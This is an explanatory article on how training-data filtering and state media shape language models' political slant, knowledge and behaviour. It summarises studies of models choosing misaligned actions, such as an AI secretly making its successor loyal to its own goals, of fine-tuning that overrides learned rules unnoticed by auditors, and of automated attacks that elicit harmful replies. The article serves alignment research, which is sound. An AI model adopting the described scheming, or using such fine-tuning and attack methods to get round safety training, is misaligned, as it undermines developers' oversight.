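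DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English only 59% of the time. Its English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy", which left little room for its Chinese answers to be more favourable. In a comparison between models, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model strongly favours China in both.

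### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes these differences, they should appear in other countries too. For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. One government's media policy can affect most of what is written in such a language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

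The less free a country's press, the more often the models portrayed its government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Tajikistan were among the countries with the least press freedom. For countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

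This result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, history and how much their people write online. To test whether some languages produce more favourable answers about any government, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, although models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of less free countries. Comparing each language with Spanish instead of English made little difference to the original result. Neither check rules out that people in less free countries write more favourably about their own governments for other reasons, such as patriotism.

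*Cross-National Audit*, the researchers' page on newer models, reports that the pattern still holds. The researchers again excluded refusals, which removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's results rest on a much more selective set of questions.

In some languages, state media makes up a large share of the text a model could learn from. Li and colleagues measured this with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, extracted from two public training corpora. State outlets supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. In languages with more text on the web, other sources dilute state media, whose share in Russian is only 1.0%.

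State ownership doesn't always mean state control. State outlets supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and all of those outlets had editorial independence. Li and colleagues therefore classified outlets by whether the government controls what they publish. Controlled outlets produced about 60% of the state media pages in Belarusian.

### Evidence for flooding and for removal

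A government that controls the press can publish its own account of events and ban all others. The Llama experiment tested only the effect of publishing, because the researchers added scripted articles to the training data and deleted nothing. None of their six studies isolates the effect of removing other accounts.

In Good Authority, the researchers argue that removal does matter, because when a government forbids the local press to criticize it, the training data contains less criticism and the models' answers change accordingly. This is a reasonable inference from how models learn, and the encyclopedia comparison fits it. But the first two studies could only find text that exists, not text that was removed, and the comparisons between languages measure the combined effect of everything a government does to the media. In the 37-country study, the pattern remained when the researchers replaced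 the press freedom scores with other measures, including how often governments block political websites. Governments that block websites often publish propaganda as well, so this result doesn't separate the effect of removal from the effect of propaganda.

A direct test would require an uncensored version of the Chinese web. The Llama experiment lacked one because even its general web text came largely from people writing under Chinese censorship. Waight and colleagues acknowledge, as their second main limit, that none of their experiments can show what a commercial model would be like if it had never learned from the products of state media control.

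The difference matters for what a model knows because flooding, as in the Dorvik example, leaves the outnumbered accounts in the corpus. The Llama model that described China as a democracy may therefore have kept all its earlier facts. The researchers scored how favourable its answers were and did not test whether it had lost knowledge, so their results are evidence about associations and judgements.

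In the English-language web crawls that Li and colleagues examined, government-controlled outlets produced 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the increase came in 2016 and late 2024. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. In late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, which keeps pages out of the corpus without any censorship.

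The 93% figure needs two qualifications. State media of any kind made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025. The researchers also applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year; with the 2022 classification, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. Li and colleagues didn't train models on these crawls, so the effect of the shift on chatbots' answers is unknown.

State media can also affect a chatbot's answers without being in the training corpus, if the chatbot looks up documents before replying. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. When they gave articles from a country's state media to four models, the answers moved towards that country's territorial claims. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had the strongest effect.

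### A developer that filtered out Russian state narratives

In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, Margaret Roberts stressed that her team had found no evidence that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies try to please those governments. But *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of the news-rating company NewsGuard, who has warned that state-backed outlets often publish false claims mainly to get them into AI models.

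The Latvian company Tilde has tried to keep such material out of TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. The model's sources included CulturaX and one of the corpora that Li and colleagues searched. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company filtered the Russian text. Tilde first removed websites on blacklists of domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the European Union. The remaining text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material. Tilde then divided it into 200 groups, using a statistical method that sorts documents into topics by the words they contain, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. The filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

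The second step helps catch state phrasing on ordinary websites, which the first step's blacklists miss. But it selects documents by subject, not viewpoint. It could group an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war in Ukraine with a Kremlin press release and delete both. It could also delete a scholarly history of the Soviet Union, or an essay by a gay Russian about his own life. TildeOpen can still learn about these subjects from text in its other languages, but it has less Russian text on them from every point of view.

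Tilde's filter therefore reduces the Russian government's influence on the model by increasing Tilde's own. The developers of Olmo 3 made a similar choice when they discarded post-training examples that reflected "Chinese political values". It is hard to tell from TildeOpen's test results whether the filter had the intended effect. Bergmanis and colleagues compared the model with similar ones on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading comprehension, and general knowledge and reasoning. None measures whether the model's answers about Russia or Ukraine favor one side.

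## What a model knows after a subject is removed from its training text

A filter like Tilde's deletes text about a subject, but the model may still learn about that subject from the remaining text. Researchers have measured how much it learns by removing chosen facts, or a whole field such as medicine, from a corpus and testing models trained on the rest. The result depends heavily on how much text they remove around each fact.

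### Sentences, documents and tokens

Suppose a newspaper article in the corpus begins, "Dockworkers in Dorvik walked out on Monday. On Wednesday soldiers opened fire on the pickets. Forty people died." A filter that deletes every sentence naming both Dorvik and soldiers would leave this passage untouched, because no sentence names both. The model processes the sentences together, so it can still learn what happened.

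A document filter could delete the whole article, including unrelated material such as a paragraph on shipping prices, but it would probably keep a travel guide that mentions the shooting in half a sentence. Rathi and Radford ran into both problems when they filtered medical text from a corpus of educational web pages. Their document filter flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so most of the documents the filter kept still contained some. A model can learn from many such brief mentions. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

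A token filter can cut the half-sentence from the travel guide and keep the rest, but it relies on a classifier to decide which tokens belong to the subject. Rathi and Radford point out that the tokens that look medical may not be exactly the ones that make a model better at medicine, and some influential text could pass the filter.

### Replaying part of a model's training

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested document removal on OLMo 2, an earlier version of the Allen Institute's open model. The institute publishes the training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during pretraining, so the researchers could load a saved copy, change the documents in the next stretch of text, and repeat that part of the training. They then checked whether the retrained model still learned facts, such as the capital of France, that the original model had first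 answered correctly at the end of that stretch.

Researchers first took a stretch of training text and replaced every document that named both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". This changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. When the researchers instead replaced every document that named either half, which changed between 17% and 44% of the documents, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

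Adding text had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved documents that name both halves of a fact to an earlier part of training, the models learned more of those facts early, but not all of them.

Many facts can't be expressed as a pair of names, so the researchers also used search software to find the 1,000 documents most relevant to each exam question in a set. Replacing these documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to 48% on one set of science questions, but only from 90% to 76% on a broader exam. Guessing the most common answer would have scored about 25% on both.

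This experiment probably underestimates the effect of complete removal. The researchers changed only one short stretch of training at a time, and the saved copies had already learned from earlier text that might have contained the same facts. The researchers also suggest that a model may connect two names through a chain of documents even if no single document contains both.

### Deleting facts from Persian text

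In September 2026, Oji, Braun and colleagues reported a more complete test in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model trained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They repeated this with several versions of the Persian corpus, each missing different sentences, to see which of 500 facts the model could still recall in Persian.

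Each fact had a subject and an object, such as Albert Einstein and Princeton, where he died. The researchers put the correct object and each of four wrong ones into a Persian sentence, then counted how often the model assigned the highest probability to the correct sentence. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They chose wrong answers that were hard to rule out. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, they used other large Iranian cities.

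| Persian text used in training | Share of Persian text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (English-only model) | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% |
| No sentences naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Random sentences removed, but none naming a subject or object | 7.79% | 47.2% |

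Training on the full corpus raised accuracy about 21 points above the English-only model's. When the researchers deleted only the sentences that named both halves of a fact, about two-thirds of that gain remained. When they deleted every sentence that named the subject, less than a third remained. Randomly deleting almost as much text had no measurable effect, so the loss came from removing the facts rather than from shrinking the corpus.

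Some of the remaining knowledge could have come from English, so the researchers looked at each model's Persian answers on the facts it got wrong in English. After the narrower deletion, the model still answered 30.1% of these correctly, compared with 32.1% for the model trained on the full corpus and 24.1% for the English-only model. The Persian text must therefore still have supplied some facts. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned them from documents that named the subject in one sentence and the object in another. After the wider deletion, the figure fell to 24.4%, about the same as for the English-only model.

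Replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones, which named the subject but gave no relevant facts, lowered accuracy further. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeated bland mentions may have weakened what the model had learned about the subject in English, or that the repetition itself did harm. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, a censor who replaces reports with uninformative text could do more damage than one who only deletes them.

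### Facts that return from another language

Even after the wider deletion, the model chose the right answer in Persian for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't. Some knowledge had therefore transferred between the languages, but most had not.

The facts that carried over from English to Persian were mainly about subjects that English text mentions often. The model gave correct Persian answers for 41.5% of the internationally known facts that it knew in English, but only 25.0% of the facts about Persian culture and history. The typical subject appeared in the English corpus about 196,000 times in the first group and 284 times in the second.

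This matters for state censorship, which usually affects one language more than others. Foreign newspapers might have reported the Dorvik shooting, but a few hundred mentions abroad may not be enough for a model to recall it in the local language. A model would be more likely to recall an event as famous as the 1989 protests in Beijing. The Persian model had only 572 million parameters, and Persian and English use different scripts, so facts may transfer more easily in larger models or between more similar languages.

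### Copies, wrong dates and scattered hints

Near-copies are another source of leakage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages. For every passage they investigated, the researchers found near-copies that their filter had missed. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and what remained was mostly predictable patterns such as Roman numerals in order. The test measures recitation, so it doesn't show how much a model can learn from a full paraphrase, but a censor who searches only for known wordings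 will miss paraphrases too.

Models trained only on old text show how hard it is to remove a whole period of history. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe trying to train a 13-billion-parameter model only on text from before 1931, using a classifier to filter out documents that mentioned later things. The model still knew that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, as well as some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. They explain that such knowledge can come from misdated documents, or from old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

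Tools for preparing a corpus can also reintroduce material that developers meant to exclude. Levine and colleagues found that newer software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts into old texts. Post-training is also a risk, because developers often use examples written by other models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, therefore accepted only example replies whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". They still consider it difficult to remove all later information.

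A model can also work out a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away from the hidden one. The model could then often say that City 50337 was Paris, and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the distances again.

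The conditions favoured this inference, because the model had already learned about Paris in pretraining and saw about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex facts. A few dozen funeral notices with the same date would be a much weaker clue to what happened in Dorvik. The experiment shows that a model can infer a fact even after every direct statement of it is removed, but such inference is probably a less common source of leakage than copies and passing mentions.

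### Removing medicine from the corpus

Rathi and Radford tried to remove the whole field of medicine from their models' knowledge. They were ultimately concerned with dangerous biology, but their models were too small to show meaningful ability in it, so they used medicine as a substitute. They wanted the models to be as bad as possible at medicine while remaining good at other subjects, including biology, the most closely related one.

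Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared document filtering with token masking, which only cancels the loss on medical tokens, and token removal, which also blanks those tokens out.

To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford first looked inside an existing model, Gemma 2, and found about 600 patterns of activity that respond to medical content. They marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of these patterns, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. The classifier used the words on both sides of each token, which helps it distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer.

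They expressed the effect of filtering as a "compute slowdown". Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, and a model trained with more of it usually predicts text better. For each filtered model, they estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model would need for the same medical loss

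For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. After token removal, the model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Larger models in this experiment also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 to one with about 22 million. That last model is smaller than any in the main comparison, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be extrapolated beyond the sizes tested and is best read as a rough estimate.

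The slowdown grew with model size for all three kinds of filtering. Rathi and Radford caution that this may not continue, because much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. A small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective, and so did starting late. When Rathi and Radford masked medical tokens only after the first 40% of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller.

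To test whether filtering reduced medical knowledge as well as the ability to predict medical text, Rathi and Radford gave their largest models multiple-choice exams. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. In non-medical subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model, apart from a slight drop in biology after token filtering. Near-chance scores are limited evidence in models this small, however. Even without filtering, the smaller models in the series were too weak at medicine for the exams to show any effect.

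### What the filtered models answered

Rathi and Radford next gave the largest models chat training and asked them common health questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. In the text of their paper, they report that token filtering made correct answers about 10 times rarer, but in a chart caption they put it at up to 20 times. Document filtering had a smaller effect. The table paraphrases answers to two of the five randomly chosen questions they published.

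| Training text | How do adults usually get botulism? | How can you tell a cold from Covid? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | By eating food contaminated with a particular bacterium | A cold starts with a sore throat and runny nose and usually lasts 7 to 10 days |
| Document filtering | From food poisoning, for example by Salmonella or E. coli | A cold occurs when the temperature is below 4°C, Covid when it is below 21°C |
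| Token masking | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Both go with temperatures below 0°C, but Covid is a virus and a cold is a disease |
| Token removal | Botulism is the formation of a new, larger cell, often by cell division | Both are a lack of heat, below about 10°C |

The filtered models seem to have relied on what they had learned about the remaining words. They had learned "cold" as a kind of weather, for example, so they answered with temperatures. None of the 15 published answers from filtered models includes a statement that the model didn't know. Chat training had taught the models to answer questions helpfully, and they did so whether or not they had the information.

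Most users would notice that bullying doesn't cause botulism. They might not notice the mistake when the document-filtered model confidently described diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, as a rare genetic condition of the pancreas that affects about 1 in 1,000 people. This answer is more likely to mislead than the nonsense about cell division, although the model that gave it had lost less medical knowledge overall. A model with a gap in its political knowledge could also mislead users, like the one that reported a regatta in Dorvik. Larger models may write more plausible falsehoods or may be better at recognizing what they don't know, and these experiments can't show which.

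### Putting medicine back by fine-tuning

Someone with a copy of a filtered model can try to restore the missing subject by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine normally and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as much medical text as the unlearned one, the model with token masking needed 3 times as much, and the model with token removal needed 13 times as much.

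These ratios don't show how little text was necessary. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar test on models with about 1 billion parameters. Only 100,000 tokens of medical papers were enough to overcome document filtering in this test, and 230,000 to overcome token removal. 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a short book, which can't contain much of medicine. The models had probably regained the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before they could have regained the knowledge, so the test may underestimate how much of the subject was still missing.

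Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger method than filtering. They removed medical documents from the corpus, but after every 50 steps of normal pretraining they trained on some of them for one step in the opposite direction, making the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring normal predictions then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability.

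### Teaching filtered models to refuse

A developer who removes a dangerous subject from the training text may still want the model to decline questions about it instead of making up answers. Filtering could make this harder, since a model without medical knowledge could have trouble recognizing a medical question. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests normally, then tried new questions of both kinds.

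The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. The model with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, partly because of the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests.

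Rathi and Radford think the models learned to distinguish text they had been trained on from text they had not. After token removal, a medical question is full of unfamiliar words, which the model can easily use as a signal to refuse. This would also explain why the other two methods had weaker results. Token masking leaves medical words visible as context, and document filtering leaves them scattered through the pages it keeps, so the words are not wholly unfamiliar in either case.

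A further test supports this explanation. Simple classifiers using the models' internal representations could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But the classifiers were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease after token filtering. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine while answering questions about another.

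The same signal would probably be weaker for censored political topics. Medicine has a large specialized vocabulary, whereas an account of the Dorvik shooting uses words like "soldiers", "strike" and "June", which are common in any corpus. If the reports were missing from a model's training text, a question about them would still contain few unfamiliar words, except perhaps the name of the town.

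## Whether filtering changes values or only facts

Filtering medical text out of a corpus leaves a model ignorant of medicine. It is less clear that filtering can change a model's values, as a censor may want when deleting accounts of a shooting to change how the model judges soldiers who fire on strikers. O'Brien and colleagues speculated that filtering works well against precise knowledge but not against propensities, which would explain why their results seemed to conflict with two other studies.

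### Why knowledge and propensities might differ

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dangerous biology out of a training corpus, and the resulting models had little knowledge of the subject even after heavy retraining. Two other teams filtered out toxic or harmful text and found that this sometimes made a model's good behavior harder to maintain.

The proposed explanation is that the teams removed different kinds of things. The method for altering a particular virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model can hardly learn it if a filter removes them all. Rudeness requires no such information, and a model can learn it from novels, arguments and comment sections that no filter would remove entirely. A model may agree to help build a weapon and then give useless instructions, in which case it has the propensity without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues list toxicity, attempted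 compliance with harmful requests and "aligning with a particular set of principles" as propensities, and the last of these is close to a value.

One of their failed experiments also fits the distinction. They had another model rewrite biology documents to include errors, then mixed these into the last part of pretraining. This didn't suppress biological knowledge any better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they still learned enough biology from the false documents to guess better. Removing text therefore worked for precise facts and adding text didn't, whereas most studies of behaviour have found the reverse.

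### Cleaner text and worse behaviour

The earliest of these studies is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). The researchers scored documents for toxicity, then pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on corpora filtered at different thresholds. The models trained on the most heavily filtered corpora wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. The model best at identifying it was trained on a corpus with its least toxic documents removed.

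Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked what happens when developers then try to make such models polite. They pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, adding between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. The table gives average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one set of test prompts.

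| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful replies | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on ranked pairs of replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment it was less toxic, though only slightly with prompting and with training on example replies. Weak steering gives the clearest comparison because it barely affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering harmed that ability in both models, but more in the one trained on 4chan. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, that model's advantage under steering shrank.

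Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated method that searches for prompts likely to produce harmful replies. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model trained with toxic text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 prompts, that last gap is 15 replies and could be due to chance. The evidence that toxic text made the model easier to detoxify is much stronger than the evidence that it made the model harder to attack.

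In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They gave each model post-training that included refusals, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even though it is unrelated to safety. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

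The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, while one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied 43.8% of the time. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful pages, which explained why the content was sensitive, reduced the rate to 33.6%. Invented dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request brought it down to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong brought it down to 20.0%.

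The rise of 5 percentage points suggests that filtering can backfire, but it has other possible causes. Keeping only the safest pages also removes a lot of ordinary information, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may have been worse in general. The test also measures how well refusals survive further training. Before the further training on mathematics, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with almost no harmful requests.

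Filtering can still affect propensities. Longpre and colleagues found that it reduced toxic writing, and Li and colleagues found the same before any treatment. The evidence better fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, that filtering can change what a model does by default but doesn't make good behaviour durable and may make later correction less effective.

### Recognizing something in order to avoid it

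Both 2025 studies offer a similar explanation, which is that a model must be able to recognize harmful text in order to avoid producing it. Li and colleagues give the more detailed account. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space of internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept i as

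Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Steering the model one unit away from toxicity would then also push it 0.8 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.1, steering would do little besides reduce toxicity.

In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, Li and colleagues found that concepts that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement, which fell as they added examples. They tested the larger models indirectly, by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from each model's internal activity. On average, the classifiers were only about 1 percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 4chan data, but the gain was larger in some parts of the model, and steering uses the parts where the classifiers are most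 accurate.

The explanation is plausible for toxicity but doesn't hold everywhere. Rathi and Radford's model with the least exposure to medical words learned best to refuse health questions, probably because the unfamiliar words made those questions easy to identify. Requests for insults or fraud mostly use familiar words, so a model can't rely on that signal. A model also may not need raw harmful content to learn what is harmful, since Maini and colleagues got better results from pages that described such content critically.

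Another experiment found that the effects of bad examples in pretraining can outlast corrective training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks, each with a correct version and a "misaligned" one, and varied how much of the misaligned version appeared in pretraining. All the models then had corrective training, followed by training on misaligned answers to a single task. The more misaligned data a model had seen in pretraining, the more widely the bad behaviour spread to other tasks. Exposure may therefore make a tendency easier to suppress and easier to bring back.

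### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the most direct comparison between removing text and adding it. They tested whether a language model behaves badly partly because it has read so much about AI systems behaving badly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI.

To make the filtered corpus, the researchers deleted documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that mentioned an intelligent machine alongside words like "kills" or "deceives". This removed about 9% of the documents, which they replaced with repeated text from the rest of the corpus. For other versions, they had language models write millions of articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved well in one set and badly in the other.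 Each set made up about 1% of the training text of the model that received it.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on questions about situations that the added documents also covered. The last two columns show results after the models received the same post-training, with and without an opening instruction that told the model it was an AI assistant.

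| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training, told it is an AI assistant | After post-training, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 50.8% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4.2% | 10.6% | 15.6% |

Filtering reduced the base model's rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it by 36. On questions about situations the added documents didn't cover, they still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, compared with 22% for filtering alone.

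Post-training shrank the effect of filtering to 4 points when the researchers didn't tell the model it was an AI, but left it at almost 10 points when they did. The second figure is more comparable with the base models' result, because every base-model prompt also began by telling the model it was an AI. After post-training, filtering made little difference only in the models that were also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues conclude from these models that developers who add such documents don't also need to filter. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that post-training erases the effects of filtering.

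The effect of filtering is also less certain than the table suggests. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the two actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score 50%. The unfiltered base model chose by position more than any other model, which may account for some of its 44.7% score. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, because of the cost. On a separate personality test, the filtered base model gave more manipulative and callous answers than the unfiltered one. The researchers think it had learned too little about how an AI would behave, and that this moved its answers closer to chance.

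The documents about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. This resembles the 4chan result. But when the researchers added such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the base model chose the bad action 73.5% of the time, and after post-training it still chose it 45.7% of the time.

It's hard to say whether the documents about well-behaved AI taught values or facts. A model trained on thousands of accounts of AI systems refusing to deceive their developers may have learned only that AIs behave this way, and may answer accordingly when told it is an AI. The effect was also fairly narrow. Stories about kind and loyal AI characters that were set outside the high-stakes situations in the test helped much less. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips led all four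 main models, including the one trained on those documents, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated knowledge of a rule from the tendency to follow it. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter, whose rules sometimes require a dispatcher to hire a more expensive crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 hiring decisions in which the charter required the cheapest crew. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples changed so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

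In conversation, the two versions knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making money. The documents had therefore given the model lasting knowledge of the charter and even a habit of endorsing it, but 164 examples were enough to reverse its choices. An auditor who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

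### Beliefs in text that never states them

A filter that looks only for stated opinions can miss text that shapes a model's values, because a model can pick up a belief from text that doesn't state it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of about 343 reactions came from an imagined speaker with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or lovable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

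The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. The researchers scored only the parts on topics the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes or explains what happened. Before training, a model chose a given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards, models chose the belief behind their training text 31% to 41% of the time.

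The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Wu and colleagues asked factual questions and offered "I don't know" as an option. Models trained on an incapable speaker's reactions chose it between 2.7 and 5.6 times as often as models trained on a capable speaker's. The comparison included only questions that both kinds of model could answer when "I don't know" wasn't an option. The training had changed the models' propensity to answer without removing their knowledge.

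Wu and colleagues also checked whether a few revealing sentences caused the shift. They rated how easily a reader could guess the belief from each reaction, then trained a model on only the half where it was harder to guess. The shift was about 4 points smaller, but it spread to the other parts of the questionnaire in the same proportion. A filter that deleted the most obvious statements would therefore have weakened the effect without preventing it.

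The same could happen with political text. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that calls the Dorvik dockworkers traitors but keeps a shopkeeper's diary. The shopkeeper sighs whenever the dockworkers walk past, counts the change twice when they pay, and feels relieved when the soldiers arrive. Almost every entry reveals an opinion about the strike, but a filter that looks for insults or political claims would keep the diary because none of the entries states that opinion.

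The comparison is limited because Wu and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on text written from a single belief, whereas a pretraining corpus mixes many writers. The effect weakened when they replaced some of the reactions with ones written from a different belief. They also studied beliefs about the self, and nobody has shown that political beliefs spread in the same way. But Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, which also casts doubt on filters that check documents one at a time.

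### Whether political associations are facts or values

The death toll in Dorvik is the kind of fact O'Brien and colleagues have in mind. But a model's belief that soldiers shouldn't shoot unarmed strikers can come from texts about many countries and centuries, so deleting everything about Dorvik would hardly affect it.

Associations fall between values and facts. Baidu Baike's more negative associations for "democracy" extended to many related words and concerned no single event, so they look more like a propensity than a fact. But Brunet and colleagues nearly eliminated a gender association by deleting a small, carefully chosen set of newspaper articles, so an association can depend on relatively few documents.

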